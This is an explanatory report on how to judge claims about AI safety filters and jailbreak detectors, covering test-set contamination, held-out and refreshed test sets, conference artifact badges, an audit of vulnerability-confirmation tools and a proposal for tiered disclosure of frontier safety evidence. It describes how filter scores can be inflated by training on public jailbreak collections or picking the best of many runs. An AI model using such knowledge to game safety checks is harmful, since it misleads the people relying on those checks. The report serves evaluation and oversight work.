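Training on the published prompts can't explain the older version's two-point fall, which suggests that the new prompts are slightly harder despite the matching. The newer version fell by eight points more than the older one, and contamination is a likely reason. Researchers could also measure the effect of difficulty by adding a batch of deliberately harder new prompts and seeing how far both versions fall.

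Harmful and harmless requests can be matched, but it takes care. For every harmful request in JBB-Behaviors, the creators wrote a harmless one on exactly the same topic, so that a filter couldn't succeed just by reacting to certain words. They acknowledge that companies might disagree about whether to refuse some of the harmless ones. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* notes that JBB-Behaviors has no published measure of how well labellers agreed on each prompt, which a matched study would need.

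An easier option for a developer starting a new test is to write all the prompts, divide them at random, publish one half and keep the other secret. Random division makes the halves similar, so a later filter that does much better on the public half has probably learned from it. For the invented filter, the developer would divide the 50 templates rather than the 500 prompts. With 25 templates in each half and the correlation of 0.5 assumed earlier, the margin of error on the difference would be about eight points. The developer would need many more templates to detect a smaller difference.

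The secret half of a test set can't show whether a result carries over to prompts from other sources. Fomin's classifiers scored 0.997 on official test sets that came from the same sources as the training data, higher than in ordinary cross-validation. The scores fell only when he left whole sources out of training. Developers can run the same check while building a filter, but they have to retrain it for every source, which takes little compute for a simple classifier and can take a great deal for a large one. Outsiders who have only the finished filter can't retrain it, so they need to collect prompts from a new source. A test with fixed prompts from any source doesn't measure how well a filter resists someone who adapts their prompts to get past it.

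### What publishing a test costs

Some public test sets end up as training data. Protect AI lists one of the jailbreak collections in Young's public set among its training datasets, and Neves and colleagues trained one version of GuardNet on another of those collections. Neither detector was among the ten Young tested, so these cases don't explain his results. Training on public collections is reasonable because good examples of attacks are scarce, but a detector's score on a collection it has trained on is no longer evidence of how it handles new attacks.

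Developers can also adapt a filter to a public test without training on it. If they build 20 versions and release the one with the best score, that score will probably be higher than the filter would get on new inputs. Secret prompts can also leak indirectly. Neves and colleagues had a language model write their 50-prompt set and acknowledged that the model might have repeated publicly known attacks.

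Keeping a test secret avoids most of this but makes the result harder to check. Four common remedies strike the balance differently:

| Remedy | How it works | What it costs a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out test | An outside body keeps the prompts and runs the filter on them | The reviewer can't recount the results or check the labels, and has to trust the outside body |
| Refreshed set | New prompts regularly replace the old ones | The reviewer can check retired prompts, but scores from different rounds may not be comparable |
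| Delayed release | The developer publishes the results first and the prompts at a fixed later date | The reviewer has to wait, and customers may have moved to a newer version by then |
| Marker string | Every test file contains a unique code, so that other developers can find the files in their training data and remove them | The reviewer can check everything at once, but can't tell whether other developers removed the files |

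A held-out test protects best if the outside body limits how often a developer can submit a filter. With unlimited attempts, the developer could keep changing the filter until the score went up. The outside body should therefore publish the number of attempts, along with the labelling instructions and a measure of agreement. NIST (2026) describes this kind of arrangement in the road map for its Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation. Developers volunteer their AI models for testing on data they can't see. Its first three tasks are about image analysis and the programme tests models, not safety tools, but the same arrangement would work for a filter.

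Refreshing a test set means paying people to write and label new prompts each time. LiveBench, a test of language models, gets new questions every month. Organisers of a refreshed test for filters should also run one old, unchanged filter in every round. If its score drops from 90% to 80%, the new prompts are probably harder, and readers shouldn't blame other filters for a similar drop.

Delaying the release of the prompts takes the developer little extra work, and a hash published with the results lets reviewers confirm later that the prompts are the original ones. Without access to the version the developer tested, reviewers can check the labels but not the tool's verdicts. The protection ends when the prompts are released, so the developer needs a new set for later versions. Some prompts may be too dangerous to release.

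Marker strings are the easiest remedy to apply, but also the weakest. They work only if other developers exclude the marked files from training data, and they are lost when someone copies the prompts without the rest of the file. A language model that can reproduce a marker string was probably trained on the marked files. Outsiders can't use this check on a filter that returns only a score, because it can't output the string.

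A developer can combine these remedies. The invented filter's developer could publish ten of the 50 templates with all their records and give an outside body the other 40 and a copy of version 2.1. Reviewers could check the labels on the ten straight away and ask the outside body to rerun the rest. When a new set replaced the old one, the developer could release any of the 40 that were safe to publish.

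## What does it show when someone else reruns the artifacts?

A reviewer who has version 2.1 of the hypothetical filter, the 500 prompts labeled harmful and the developer's script can run the test again. If the filter again blocks 480 prompts, the reviewer has reproduced the result. That makes a typing error in the report unlikely and shows that the script works on another computer. It doesn't show that the 500 prompts were harmful.

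Computer science conferences have the most experience with this kind of checking. In 2011, a software engineering conference became the first to offer it, according to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), and most leading conferences in the field now do the same.

### How conference evaluators work

USENIX Security 2026 required authors to put the artifacts for accepted papers in a permanent public archive or justify withholding them. USENIX rejects papers whose authors do neither. Authors could then request a second check of whether the artifacts work and produce the paper's results. At least two committee members examine each submission, and secartifacts allows about four weeks for them to exchange questions and fixes with the authors.

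Under secartifacts' *Evaluator guide*, evaluators first check that they have the necessary hardware and files, then run the experiments. They also have to read the code, because a program can print the right number without doing what the paper describes. A script that printed "480 of 500" without calling the filter would pass if evaluators checked only the output. Evaluators don't have to judge whether the research is sound, since a different committee has already accepted the paper, but they can report a flaw to the organisers if they notice one.

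Authors can fix bugs throughout artifact evaluation, and evaluators judge the last version, no matter how many problems they found earlier. The badge therefore applies to the repaired artifact, which may differ from the code that produced the paper's numbers. At USENIX Security, final papers are due before the optional check begins, so an evaluator who gets a different number can refuse the badge only after the paper is finished.

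### What each badge covers

Many conferences use badges from the ACM, sometimes with small changes:

| Badge | What someone other than the authors has done | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Artifacts available | Checked that relevant files are in a permanent public archive | Whether the files work |
| Artifacts evaluated: functional | Checked the documentation and contents, and run the software | Whether the results match the paper |
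| Artifacts evaluated: reusable | Done the same, and judged that others could adapt the artifacts for new work | Whether the results match the paper |
| Results reproduced | Obtained the main results with the authors' artifacts | Whether the authors' test data and labels were right |
| Results replicated | Obtained the main results with artifacts made independently | Whether both teams made the same mistake |

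*Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* (2026) points out that only the last two badges indicate that someone verified the results. ETAPS, a group of European software conferences, will give the "available" badge even to artifacts that partly contradict the paper. ETAPS also explains that ordinary artifact evaluation can't lead to the "replicated" badge, because evaluators work with the authors' own files.

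A "Functional" badge can show less about a commercial tool than its name suggests. At the Privacy Enhancing Technologies Symposium (PETS), authors who can't share a proprietary model may replace that stage of the artifact with a simplified version or run it on dummy data, according to secartifacts' *Badges*. A filter company could therefore earn the badge with a simplified version of the filter it sells.

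The PETS rule of thumb for "reproduced" is that the evaluator's number should be within 5% of the published one. This suits some measurements better than others. For the invented filter's detection rate of 96%, anything above 91.2% would count, even though the share of missed prompts could then be more than twice what the developer reported. For the false positive rate of 2%, the evaluator would have to get between 19 and 21 refusals. PETS also lets evaluators consider qualitative agreement. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy's *Badges* also allows smaller versions of long experiments if the authors explain convincingly why they are meaningful. Readers should therefore look for the evaluator's actual numbers and the size of the rerun.

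The wording of the badges leaves a lot to individual judgement. In *Agent-Based Software Artifact Evaluation*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had AI agents award badges to 60 artifacts and compared their decisions with people's. Giving the agents detailed criteria instead of the ACM's policy raised exact agreement by 11 to 28 percentage points.

Fewer artifacts earn the more demanding badges. Of 114 artifacts evaluated for the 2026 NDSS security conference, 112 earned the "available" badge, 97 "functional" and 70 "reproduced", according to secartifacts' *Results*. The 44 without a "reproduced" badge didn't necessarily fail, because authors at these conferences usually choose which badges to apply for.

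Many AI papers never go through artifact evaluation. Siddiq, Islam-Gomes and colleagues (2025) found in *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* that, as of November 2025, three of the main machine learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, had no artifact evaluation track or badges. These conferences instead used checklists that authors fill in themselves.

### Did this code produce the published numbers?

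Keita and Homan (2026), in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, object that the functional and reusable badges show what code can do but not what it did in the reported experiments. An author could publish numbers from an unusually good run and submit working code that normally gives worse ones. The "reproduced" badge makes this harder, but a 5% tolerance still leaves some room for it.

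Keita and Homan want a separate program to observe each run and an outside service to sign the record. The record would include failed and interrupted runs, so an author couldn't test 20 sets of prompts under observation and report only the best. They acknowledge that the author could still do other runs with the observer switched off. They have built software of this kind, K-Veritas, so they have an interest in persuading conferences to require it. A signed record would connect the filter's 96% to a real run, but wouldn't reveal a wrong label.

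### How long artifacts keep working

A results-reproduced badge describes an artifact at the time of its evaluation. In *Measuring Ease of Reuse for Security Research Artifacts with Results-Reproduced Badges*, Mirkovic, Liang and Balenson (2026) tried to use 97 artifacts that had earned that badge or its equivalent at two security conferences. They generally allowed an hour for each and didn't contact the authors. Twelve artifacts were missing or incomplete, 23 needed hardware or software that isn't widely available, 19 didn't run within the hour, and the remaining 43 ran. In *Even Verified Cybersecurity Research Artifacts Can Be Hard to Reuse*, an article from the researchers' institute, Ballon (2026) reports that three artifacts that had worked during the study stopped working within four months.

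The team didn't check whether the papers' claims were right, so the 54 failures aren't evidence against the original results. They do mean that a customer who wants to rerun a test should try soon after publication.

Unrecorded versions are a common problem. Siddiq and colleagues examined 640 papers on the use of language models in software engineering, and 34 of the papers from 2025 had at least one badge. Half of those 34 had versioning problems, such as unspecified library versions or a reference to the "latest" model. This would be especially serious for a filter that customers use over the internet. The company can replace the filter without changing its address, so a reviewer who reran the test a month later might be testing a different tool.

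The evidence on how much artifact evaluation helps is mixed. Keita and Homan cite an earlier study of nearly 750 machine learning papers at four security conferences, in which 40% of the papers had artifacts and 44% of those artifacts ran. The study found no statistically significant change in availability or functionality after the conferences introduced evaluation committees. *Beyond Reproducibility*, however, cites research on security conferences showing that evaluation raises success rates. Both findings could be true if evaluation improves the artifacts that go through it, but too few do to change the overall rate.

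### Chen's four levels

All the studies above stop at whether the software runs or gives the published number. Chen's August 2026 study of tools that use language models to confirm software vulnerabilities goes further. It has four levels:

| Level | What the auditor has to establish | Chen's result |
|---|---|---|
| Available | The public can reach the artifact | 59 of 104 papers |
| Runnable | The artifact completes its intended task, as supplied or after minor repair | 10 of 18 sampled papers as supplied, 11 after repair |
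| Signal-producing | The run produces a possible sign of the vulnerability, such as a crash | 34 of 87 runs in one benchmark |
| Semantically confirmed | The sign matches the vulnerability, and is absent with harmless input and on repaired software | 2 of those 34, with some audits unfinished |

The first two results count papers and the last two count runs within a single benchmark, so multiplying them wouldn't give a success rate for the field.

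Chen searched three databases and screened 552 candidate papers. The most common reason for exclusion, which applied to 249 papers, was not dealing with a real, catalogued vulnerability. Chen then sampled 18 of the 59 papers with reachable artifacts and ran each artifact as supplied. If an artifact failed, Chen allowed repairs to the software environment, such as installing a missing library, but didn't change the attack program or the success check. Ten artifacts worked as supplied, one more worked after a repair, and seven still failed. Common causes of failure were missing lists of required libraries and dependence on outside services or data. The final success rate was 61%, with a wide 95% interval of 39% to 80% because the sample was only 18 papers.

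The limit on repairs matters because a reviewer who rewrites an attack until it works has tested a new attack. For the invented filter, installing a library is a repair, but changing the threshold from 0.7 to 0.6 gives a result for a different configuration.

### Scripts that named a different vulnerability

Chen ran all 102 cases in the benchmark. Each case has a folder labelled with a vulnerability's catalogue number, and a script that is supposed to trigger that vulnerability. In 58 cases, the script contained a different number from the one on the folder.

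Some of these numbers may just be left over from an earlier script. Chen describes two cases in which the script actually tested a different vulnerability and mentions several more, but doesn't give a total. Someone who only reran those scripts could see a convincing signal and credit it to the wrong vulnerability. A filter's test data can have the same fault, for example if a file labelled "requests for harmful information" consists mostly of prompt injections.

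### Retesting with harmless input and repaired software

Before running the benchmark, Chen wrote down the behaviour each vulnerability should cause. Of the 34 signals, 23 matched what Chen had written. Two further tests could then show whether a signal came from the vulnerability.

Chen tried to retest 33 signals, including four from a pilot, on repaired software, but couldn't build a repaired version for three of them. The signal persisted in 20 of the remaining 30 cases.

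The figure of 20 may be too high, however, because Chen includes cases that relied on old software archives without the necessary fix. The "repaired" version in those cases may still have had the vulnerability, so a persistent signal would not be surprising. The paper doesn't give the number of cases affected.

The other test was the negative control with harmless input. Of the 19 controls, seven raised false alarms and nine correctly produced no signal. Two didn't apply because harmful and harmless input couldn't be told apart for those vulnerabilities, and one failed for technical reasons. Among the 16 controls with a usable result, the false alarm rate was 44%.

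The tests catch different faults. Chen's case table has three signals that disappeared with harmless input but persisted on repaired software, and two with the opposite pattern. An auditor who ran only one test would have missed some bad signals.

Two cases met every criterion. Of the other 32, the case table shows 11 signals that didn't match the expected behaviour and 14 that matched it but failed at least one of the later tests. The remaining seven are undecided because a test is unfinished, impossible or not applicable.

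### The benchmark's own success checks

Each script in the benchmark also decides for itself whether the attack worked. Chen compared these decisions with the 30 verdicts from repaired software, treating a signal as genuine if it disappeared after the repair:

| | Script reported success | Script did not |
|---|---|---|
| Signal disappeared on repaired software | 6 | 4 |
| Signal persisted on repaired software | 11 | 9 |

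This gives the sensitivity of 60% (95% interval 31% to 83%) and the specificity of 45% (26% to 66%). The intervals are wide because there are so few cases.

The definition of a genuine signal is also debatable. Of the ten signals that disappeared, five hadn't matched the behaviour Chen expected, and two of the other five also appeared with harmless input, which leaves only three with no result that counts against them. All 30 cases had produced some kind of signal, so the table doesn't count vulnerabilities for which the scripts produced none.

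The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but individual cases show that the success checks can report both false successes and false failures. One script counted a deliberate safety stop in the software as the vulnerability. Another ran a working attack but reported failure because it checked for a file that the attack didn't create.

### How far Chen's results apply

The results are exploratory because Chen's planned statistical analysis needs cases from many papers, and Chen has worked through only one of the 42 set aside for it. A first look at another benchmark covered one case, in which the official solution ran but didn't pass the benchmark's own check. The rates may be very different for other vulnerability checkers.

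The study is also a preprint, released before peer review, and Chen is its only author. It mentions dual screening of the candidate papers but doesn't identify a second screener. Many of the verdicts required judgement, such as whether a crash matched the description of a vulnerability, so a second person's independent verdicts would be valuable. Chen describes the evidence bundles as open, but the paper gives no address for them.

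None of this weakens the reasoning behind the two tests. If a signal appears on software that truly no longer has the vulnerability, it can't be good evidence of the vulnerability, whatever the rate in other benchmarks.

### Four better checks for the invented filter

The filter's script compares each decision with the label in the developer's file. If 100 of the 500 "harmful" prompts are actually harmless questions, the script will still count 480 correct blocks. The file hashes will match, and ten more teams could rerun the script and all get 96%, because they would be using the same wrong labels.

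A reviewer can learn more by changing one part of the test at a time, as in the first three checks below, or by replacing the whole test:

| Check | What the reviewer changes | Result that would count against the filter or the test |
|---|---|---|
| Matched harmless prompts | What the prompt asks for, with the topic and wording kept as close as possible | The filter blocks most of the harmless versions |
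| Filter switched off | Only whether the filter is running | The test still records blocked prompts, or the model refuses nearly all of them by itself |
| Fresh labels | Who decides which prompts are harmful | Many labels change |
| Independently written test | The prompts, labels and scoring code | The detection rate is far below 96% |

Matched harmless prompts are the closest equivalent of repaired software. For a template about getting into a stranger's email account, the harmless version could be about getting back into your own. The developer's 1,000 harmless prompts are a poor substitute if most are about recipes and travel, since a filter could separate those from attacks by topic alone.

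The reviewer should write one harmless version of each of the 50 templates and ask someone else to confirm that it is harmless. If the filter blocked 40 of the 50, its false positive rate on these prompts would be 80%, with a 95% interval of 67% to 89%. Most customers' traffic contains few such prompts, so the 80% figure wouldn't replace the 2% figure. But it would show that the filter reacts mainly to the topic or wording, which the original test couldn't show.

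A reviewer can test the harness by first running it with the filter off. The number of prompts recorded as blocked should fall to zero. If it stays at 480, the harness may be counting script errors or the model's own refusals as blocks.

The reviewer can also use the same run to measure how much harm the filter prevents. The reviewer sends the 500 prompts directly to the model, without the filter, and has people, or a judge with known error rates, label the answers. If 100 prompts draw a harmful answer, and 15 of these are among the 20 prompts the filter misses, the filter prevents 85 harmful answers, or 85%. The other 395 prompts it blocks drew no harmful answer from this model. The reviewer should repeat the run several times because the model's answers can vary. The result applies only to that model.

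To get fresh labels, the reviewer needs at least two people who don't work for the developer. They should see the definition of "harmful" but not the original labels or the filter's decisions. Two prompts from each of the 50 templates would make a sample of 100, and the labellers should also get a random sample of the supposedly harmless prompts. Both samples must include prompts the filter got right, not only its mistakes.

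The independently written test takes the most work. A second team gets the filter, its settings and the definition of "harmful", but not the developer's templates. It writes its own prompts, labels and scoring code, and settles its protocol before the run. A result close to 96% would be much stronger support than another rerun, because the two teams would have to make similar mistakes to agree by accident. They could still miss the same failures, for example if both wrote prompts only in English.

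If the second team got 82%, it would have to find out why before blaming the filter. It could run its scoring code on the developer's original prompts and labels. If that gave 96%, the difference would probably come not from the scoring code but from the new labels or the new prompts, which might be harder.

A reviewer who has only a day should start with the 50 matched harmless prompts, because they require neither access to the model behind the filter nor a second team.

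## What does acceptance by a conference say about a safety claim?

If the developer of the invented filter writes a paper about the 96% result and a well-known conference accepts it, the developer can call the result "peer-reviewed". What readers can infer from that depends on what the reviewers received and what they had to do with it. NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, and USENIX Security both publish their rules. In 2026, neither required a successful rerun of the experiments for acceptance.

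### What NeurIPS reviewers receive

NeurIPS (2026) requires main-track authors to submit a single PDF with up to nine pages of main text, followed by references, any appendices and a checklist. They can add a ZIP file with up to 100 megabytes of code and data. Reviewers don't have to read the supplementary material. NeurIPS also describes appendices as optional reading in its author template and expects the paper to stand on its own. If the filter's developer mentioned the 50 templates only in an appendix, a reviewer could follow every rule and never learn about them.

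Reviewers don't have to run code either. NeurIPS only tells those who plan to run it how to do so safely, for example on a virtual machine.

Authors and reviewers don't know each other's names during the review, which is meant to make reviewing fairer. Authors leave acknowledgements out of the submission and disclose funding and competing interests only in the final version, after acceptance. Reviewers may therefore not know that a paper's authors sell the tool it evaluates.

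After the reviews arrive, authors can reply with new results but can't upload a revised paper or any other files. A reviewer who asked how the filter did on fresh prompts might get a new percentage without the records behind it. The exception is code, which authors can share through an anonymous link if a reviewer asks for it.

### The author checklist

NeurIPS rejects papers without a checklist unread. Authors answer each question with "yes", "no" or "not applicable" and a short justification, and the answers appear with the published paper. Four of the questions are especially relevant to a safety tool:

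| Subject | What authors have to answer | If the answer is "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | Do the main claims in the abstract and introduction match the paper's contribution and scope? | Reviewers will probably hold it against the paper |
| Limitations | Does the paper discuss its limitations, such as tests on only a few datasets? | The authors are admitting to limitations they haven't discussed |
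| Reproducibility | Does the paper give enough information to reproduce the main results? | Reviewers will probably hold it against the paper |
| Data and code | Are both openly available, with instructions? | Acceptable, unless the code is central to the contribution |

Answering "no" to a question on the NeurIPS paper checklist is generally not a reason for rejection. NeurIPS gives the example of a paper that leaves out error bars because they would take too much computing power. That would be a poor justification for the filter's developer, because a Wilson interval takes very little computation.

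The question about claims could catch "stops 96% of attacks", but only if the phrase were in the abstract or introduction.

### Where authors have to supply code

A paper about a harness or a new set of test prompts would probably go to the NeurIPS Evaluations and Datasets track. The track was called Datasets and Benchmarks until 2026, when NeurIPS renamed it and widened it to treat evaluation as a subject of research in its own right. Authors must explain which claims their work supports, under what assumptions and with what limitations. If their main contribution is reusable software, they must also submit code with the paper.

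NeurIPS tells reviewers of such software to check that the link works and that the code is executable and well documented. These checks should catch a harness that doesn't start, but not necessarily one that runs and records failures as successes, because reviewers don't have to regenerate the paper's numbers.

Authors must describe a new dataset in a standard machine-readable format called Croissant. Software checks that the links work and that the required fields are present. Reviewers then judge the contents, including the known biases and intended uses. In rare cases, authors can restrict access to a dataset for ethical reasons. NeurIPS gives reviewers examples of possible ethics problems, including a dataset that tests guardrails on child safety but lacks suitable access controls.

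USENIX Security went further for its 2026 conference by requiring every paper to have an "Open Science" appendix listing the artifacts needed to evaluate the work. Authors had to make these artifacts available at submission or explain why they couldn't, and reviewers could reject the explanation. USENIX (2026) also requires the appendix for the 2027 conference.

USENIX Security reviewers use the artifacts in their evaluation, which could mean anything from looking through the list of files to repeating the whole test. The optional reproducibility check happens only after acceptance.

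### What reviewers decide

NeurIPS asks reviewers to judge a paper's quality, clarity, significance and originality. Quality includes whether the evidence supports the claims, so acceptance is some evidence for a safety result. It suggests that several researchers read the paper and that those who accepted it found its argument sound enough to publish.

The standard may be lower than a customer expects. Reviewers give an overall score from 1 to 6, and they can give a solid paper with limited evaluation a 4, or "borderline accept". They also rate their confidence from 1 to 5, and the description of a 3 includes not having carefully checked the mathematics and other details. A paper on the filter could therefore be accepted with a narrow test that no reviewer had examined closely.

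NeurIPS publishes the reviews of accepted papers, without the reviewers' names. Anyone who wants to rely on the 96% figure should read them, because they show what the reviewers questioned and how the authors replied. If no reviewer mentions where the prompts came from, the acceptance adds very little evidence on that point.

A rejection is even weaker evidence about the tool. A careful test of a popular filter by standard methods might score poorly on originality, although NeurIPS counts new insights about existing methods as original, and USENIX Security invites papers that replicate earlier work. USENIX Security also rejects machine learning papers that aren't relevant enough to systems security, even if the experiments are good.

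Acceptance also applies only to the version of the tool that the paper tested. NeurIPS authors had to submit by 6 May 2026 and received decisions on 24 September. A company that updates its filter every month would have released four or five new versions in that time. At USENIX Security, authors in the first cycle submitted in August 2025 for a conference in August 2026. If the paper tested version 2.1 and the company now sells version 2.6, the reviewers have seen no results for the current product.

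The paper can also change after acceptance. NeurIPS gives authors an extra page for the final version and expects them to revise the text in response to the reviews. They can edit the title and abstract too, provided the changes aren't substantial. The published paper may therefore contain sentences that the reviewers never read.

### What isn't peer review

Developers can point to several things that look like peer review but involve no reviewers, or no favourable decision:

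| What the developer points to | What it shows |
|---|---|
| A preprint | The authors posted a paper online |
| A paper in a conference's layout | The authors used a template that anyone can download |
| A DOI from an archive | The file has a permanent identifier |
| A dataset page | Someone uploaded the data |
| A paper on a conference's review site | The authors submitted it, but the conference may have rejected it |
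| An invitation to comment or replicate | Outsiders can respond, but perhaps nobody has |

Some of these are easy to confuse with acceptance. A paper made with the NeurIPS template's preprint setting looks much like an accepted paper, except that it says "Preprint. Work in progress." at the foot of the page. Authors can choose to leave a rejected paper on OpenReview, where NeurIPS handles its reviews. The site shows the rejection, but someone who follows a link straight to the PDF might miss it. A dataset page can look official because hosting services such as Hugging Face generate part of the Croissant description automatically.

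Acceptance by a workshop is harder to interpret. Workshops often have reviewers, but NeurIPS notes that the ideas in workshop submissions may be only partly supported or still in progress. The developer should name the workshop, not just the conference that hosted it.

HOL's page on outside validation is a good example of exact labels. It marks both the replication package and the planned deposits in two archives, Zenodo and Software Heritage, as "ready not sent". It lists USENIX Security 2027 and the NeurIPS 2026 Evaluations and Datasets track as possible venues and marks both "not submitted", so readers can see that neither conference has considered HOL's work. HOL also promises not to call any review or replication independent until an outside party has done the work and there is evidence of it.

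The list still has a small drawback, because a hurried reader could notice the names of two respected conferences and overlook the words beside them. NeurIPS had stopped taking submissions for 2026 three months before the date on HOL's replication package, and HOL keeps the NeurIPS track on the page partly as an example of a suitable venue.

Once HOL submits a paper, it can label the public version "preprint, not peer-reviewed" until the decision. NeurIPS doesn't allow the public version of a submission to say that it is under review there. After acceptance, the label should give the conference, the track, the year and the version of the tool that the paper tested.

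### A proposal for stricter rules

In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and two other Oxford computer scientists (2026) argue that conferences should apply a stricter standard when a paper claims that an AI system is safe. They wrote about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, not safety tools.

They start by arguing that most of machine learning expects researchers to disclose more when a result matters more, but that the opposite is often true in frontier safety. They call this an "evidential inversion". A standard image-recognition result comes with code, the trained model and a fixed test set. In contrast, a safety score may come as a single summary figure, a search for dangerous abilities may appear only as a few paragraphs without a protocol, and conclusions about risks to society may have almost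 no traceable method.

As evidence, Vishwarupe and colleagues cite a company transparency index in which the sector averaged 40 out of 100 in 2025. They also discuss Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, which they consider unusually open. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and two outside bodies published evaluations. But important parts of the risk assessment remained redacted, and outsiders still couldn't reproduce the safety results.

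These examples are about company documents, not conference papers. Vishwarupe and colleagues don't count how many NeurIPS papers make such claims or how many of those withhold the evidence, and they rate the reproducibility of each kind of claim by their own judgement. Safety may also explain part of the pattern, since questions about nerve agents, unlike photographs of dogs, may be dangerous to publish. The inversion is plausible, but nobody has yet measured it at NeurIPS, the conference that would have to change its rules.

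### Five questions and a scope statement

The proposal would add five questions to the NeurIPS checklist:

1. Does the paper make a frontier AI safety claim?
2. For each claim, which tier of disclosure applies, and why?
3. Have the authors supplied the prompts, judging instructions, scoring criteria and version identifiers that this tier requires?
4. What is the scope of each claim?
5. Does every numerical safety claim have a confidence interval or another measure of uncertainty?

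Authors who answer "no" to question 1 can skip the rest. The others complete a claim inventory, which could take several hours. The inventory lists the artifacts, each claim's scope and disclosure tier, and any uncertainty caused by limited access or by differences between the test and real use. The current checklist covers the paper as a whole, so a weak claim can go unnoticed among several good ones. Going through the claims separately makes this less likely.

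The scope statement has four parts. The right-hand column is an adaptation for the invented filter and doesn't come from the proposal.

| Part | What authors of a frontier paper state | Possible entry for the filter |
|---|---|---|
| System | Which version they tested, such as a launch candidate or the model in public use | Version 2.1, threshold 0.7 |
| Environment | Whether the test was offline, in live use or in a protected copy of the live system | Offline, with stored prompts |
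| Components | Which other parts were active, such as monitoring, scoring or human review | Filter only, with no model behind it and no human review |
| Uncertainty | Differences between the test and real use, errors by automated judges, and whether the model may have recognised the test | 50 English templates, with unknown performance on other attacks |

If authors leave this out, reviewers should treat the claim as limited in scope, even when all the data are public.

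### Three tiers of disclosure

Vishwarupe and colleagues then tie the strength of a claim to who can inspect the evidence. The last column again applies the idea to the filter:

| Tier | Who can inspect the evidence | What the claim can support | Example for the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | An ordinary empirical conclusion at full strength | The harmless prompts and all the scores |
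| Controlled | A confidential panel or approved auditors, with a public summary | A strong conclusion with stated qualifications | The text of the 20 harmful prompts that got through |
| Restricted | No outside reviewer | Background only, not a conclusion that a safeguard is adequate or a release is justified | Private customer messages that the company can't share |

Public disclosure is the default, and authors have to justify any exception. A claim in the restricted tier can stay in the paper, but authors have to limit it to what the accessible evidence supports, which the proposal calls "right-scaling". The filter's developer could mention that customers had reported few problems, but couldn't use customers' private messages to conclude that the filter was ready for hospitals. A paper whose main result depended on restricted evidence would not be suitable for NeurIPS as an empirical safety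 paper.

Under the tiers, authors could still withhold an artifact for a good reason, but they would have to claim less. This is the most useful part of the proposal, because reviewers at USENIX Security can accept an explanation for a missing artifact without making the authors weaken the claim that depended on it.

The tiers measure access, though, not the quality of the test. A paper that based its claim on wrong labels would still be in the public tier if its authors published everything. Vishwarupe and colleagues would label it "Publicly Reproducible", which a customer could easily take to mean that someone had reproduced its results.

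### Would the proposal cover a safety tool?

The rules would apply only when authors draw a conclusion about safety, for example that a model is safe to release or that a safeguard is adequate. They would cover the claim "The filter makes this frontier model safe to release" but not a reported score such as "The filter blocked 480 of 500 test prompts."

The same sentence about a smaller model might be exempt. A model counts as frontier if its training used at least 10²⁵ operations, or if there is evidence that it has dangerous abilities such as helping with biological weapons. Those criteria make little sense for a filter, because even a tiny one may protect millions of people. To cover safety tools, a conference could apply the questions to any paper that recommends relying on a tool, whichever model the tool uses.

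Even then, the filter's developer could report just the 96% figure in the paper, answer "no" to question 1, and claim only on its website that the filter "stops 96% of attacks".

The 2026 rules of NeurIPS and USENIX Security include neither the claim inventory nor the tiers. The proposal appeared in May 2026, the month of the NeurIPS submission deadline, too late for that year's conference. Some existing requirements are similar. Authors in the Evaluations and Datasets track must explain which claims their work supports, and USENIX Security authors must list their artifacts. A conference could put claims and artifacts in one table without setting up a confidential panel.

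### Objections

Some tests may be too dangerous to publish, but Vishwarupe and colleagues say their controlled tier doesn't require publication. They compare it to medical ethics boards, which examine patient data in confidence. This works if a suitable reviewer can see the material, but if nobody can, a paper's authors must give up the strong claim even if it is true. That seems fair, since readers couldn't tell a true claim of this kind from a false one.

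Companies might also stop submitting papers. Vishwarupe and colleagues expect the prestige of peer review to keep them interested, and argue that if a company refuses even confidential review, that is informative. They offer no data on how companies would react. Their main example weakens their case, because Anthropic published its claims about Mythos Preview without a conference. A filter company needs one even less, since its customers are more likely to read its website than the NeurIPS proceedings. The stricter rules would improve the papers conferences publish but would not apply to many of the claims customers see.

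The confidential panel could also become too close to the companies it reviews, because few people have the necessary expertise. The proposed safeguards are fixed three-year terms, records of who opened which files, and a ban on members reviewing anyone they have written a paper with in the past five years. Academic members must also not have received money from a frontier company in the past two years. These rules further reduce the small number of people who could serve. The proposal is also inconsistent about who can join. The main text limits the panel to unaffiliated academics and staff of government AI institutes, but an appendix adds evaluation organisations as long as no single frontier company provides most of their funding, which would allow an organisation that got 45% of its income from one company.

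Limited capacity is probably the most serious problem. The first trial would cover at most five papers a year, with a panel of five to seven people spending a combined 40 to 60 hours on each. In the proposal's example, the evidence includes 2,400 prompts. One person reading one prompt a minute would need 40 hours, which could be all the time available for that paper. The panel would have to work from samples, and its public statement should give the sample size.

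Safety tools would give the panel less work in some cases, because the proposal lets a single expert review confidential material that isn't hazardous, such as a large set of ordinary test prompts. Much of a filter's evidence would qualify, but a vulnerability checker's working attacks probably would not, because anything involving offensive cyber capabilities has to go to the full panel. The checklist and scope statement need no panel, so a conference could introduce them first, as Vishwarupe and colleagues recommend.

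### A mistake in the sample form

To show how their proposed system would work, Vishwarupe and colleagues fill in a form for an imaginary paper. One claim in it is that a training method "reduces" a model's refusal rate on harmful prompts from 71% to 94%. They presumably meant "raises", since the rate goes up, which is the desired result for harmful prompts.

The faulty claim would pass any check that looked only for missing fields, because it has a disclosure tier, a named public test set, a difference of 23 percentage points and a 95% confidence interval. Another entry in the same sample gives the automated judge's error rate as "not estimated", yet the imaginary panel reports that the judge disagreed with most human labellers on about 8% of 200 prompts.

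Both slips are harmless in an invented example. In a real paper, a reader who saw only the word "reduces" could conclude that the training had made the model less safe. To find the mistake, a reviewer would have to read the sentence and compare the two percentages. This takes a few seconds, but it isn't one of the five questions.

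## What can an outside reviewer with confidential access conclude?

The confidential panel for conference papers from Vishwarupe and colleagues is still only a proposal, but some AI companies already show outside reviewers material that the public can't see. The developer of the invented filter could do the same by giving a reviewer its internal logs and the text of the 20 harmful prompts that got through. The public would see the reviewer's report but not most of the evidence behind it, so readers would need to know what the reviewer checked and what the reviewer took on trust.

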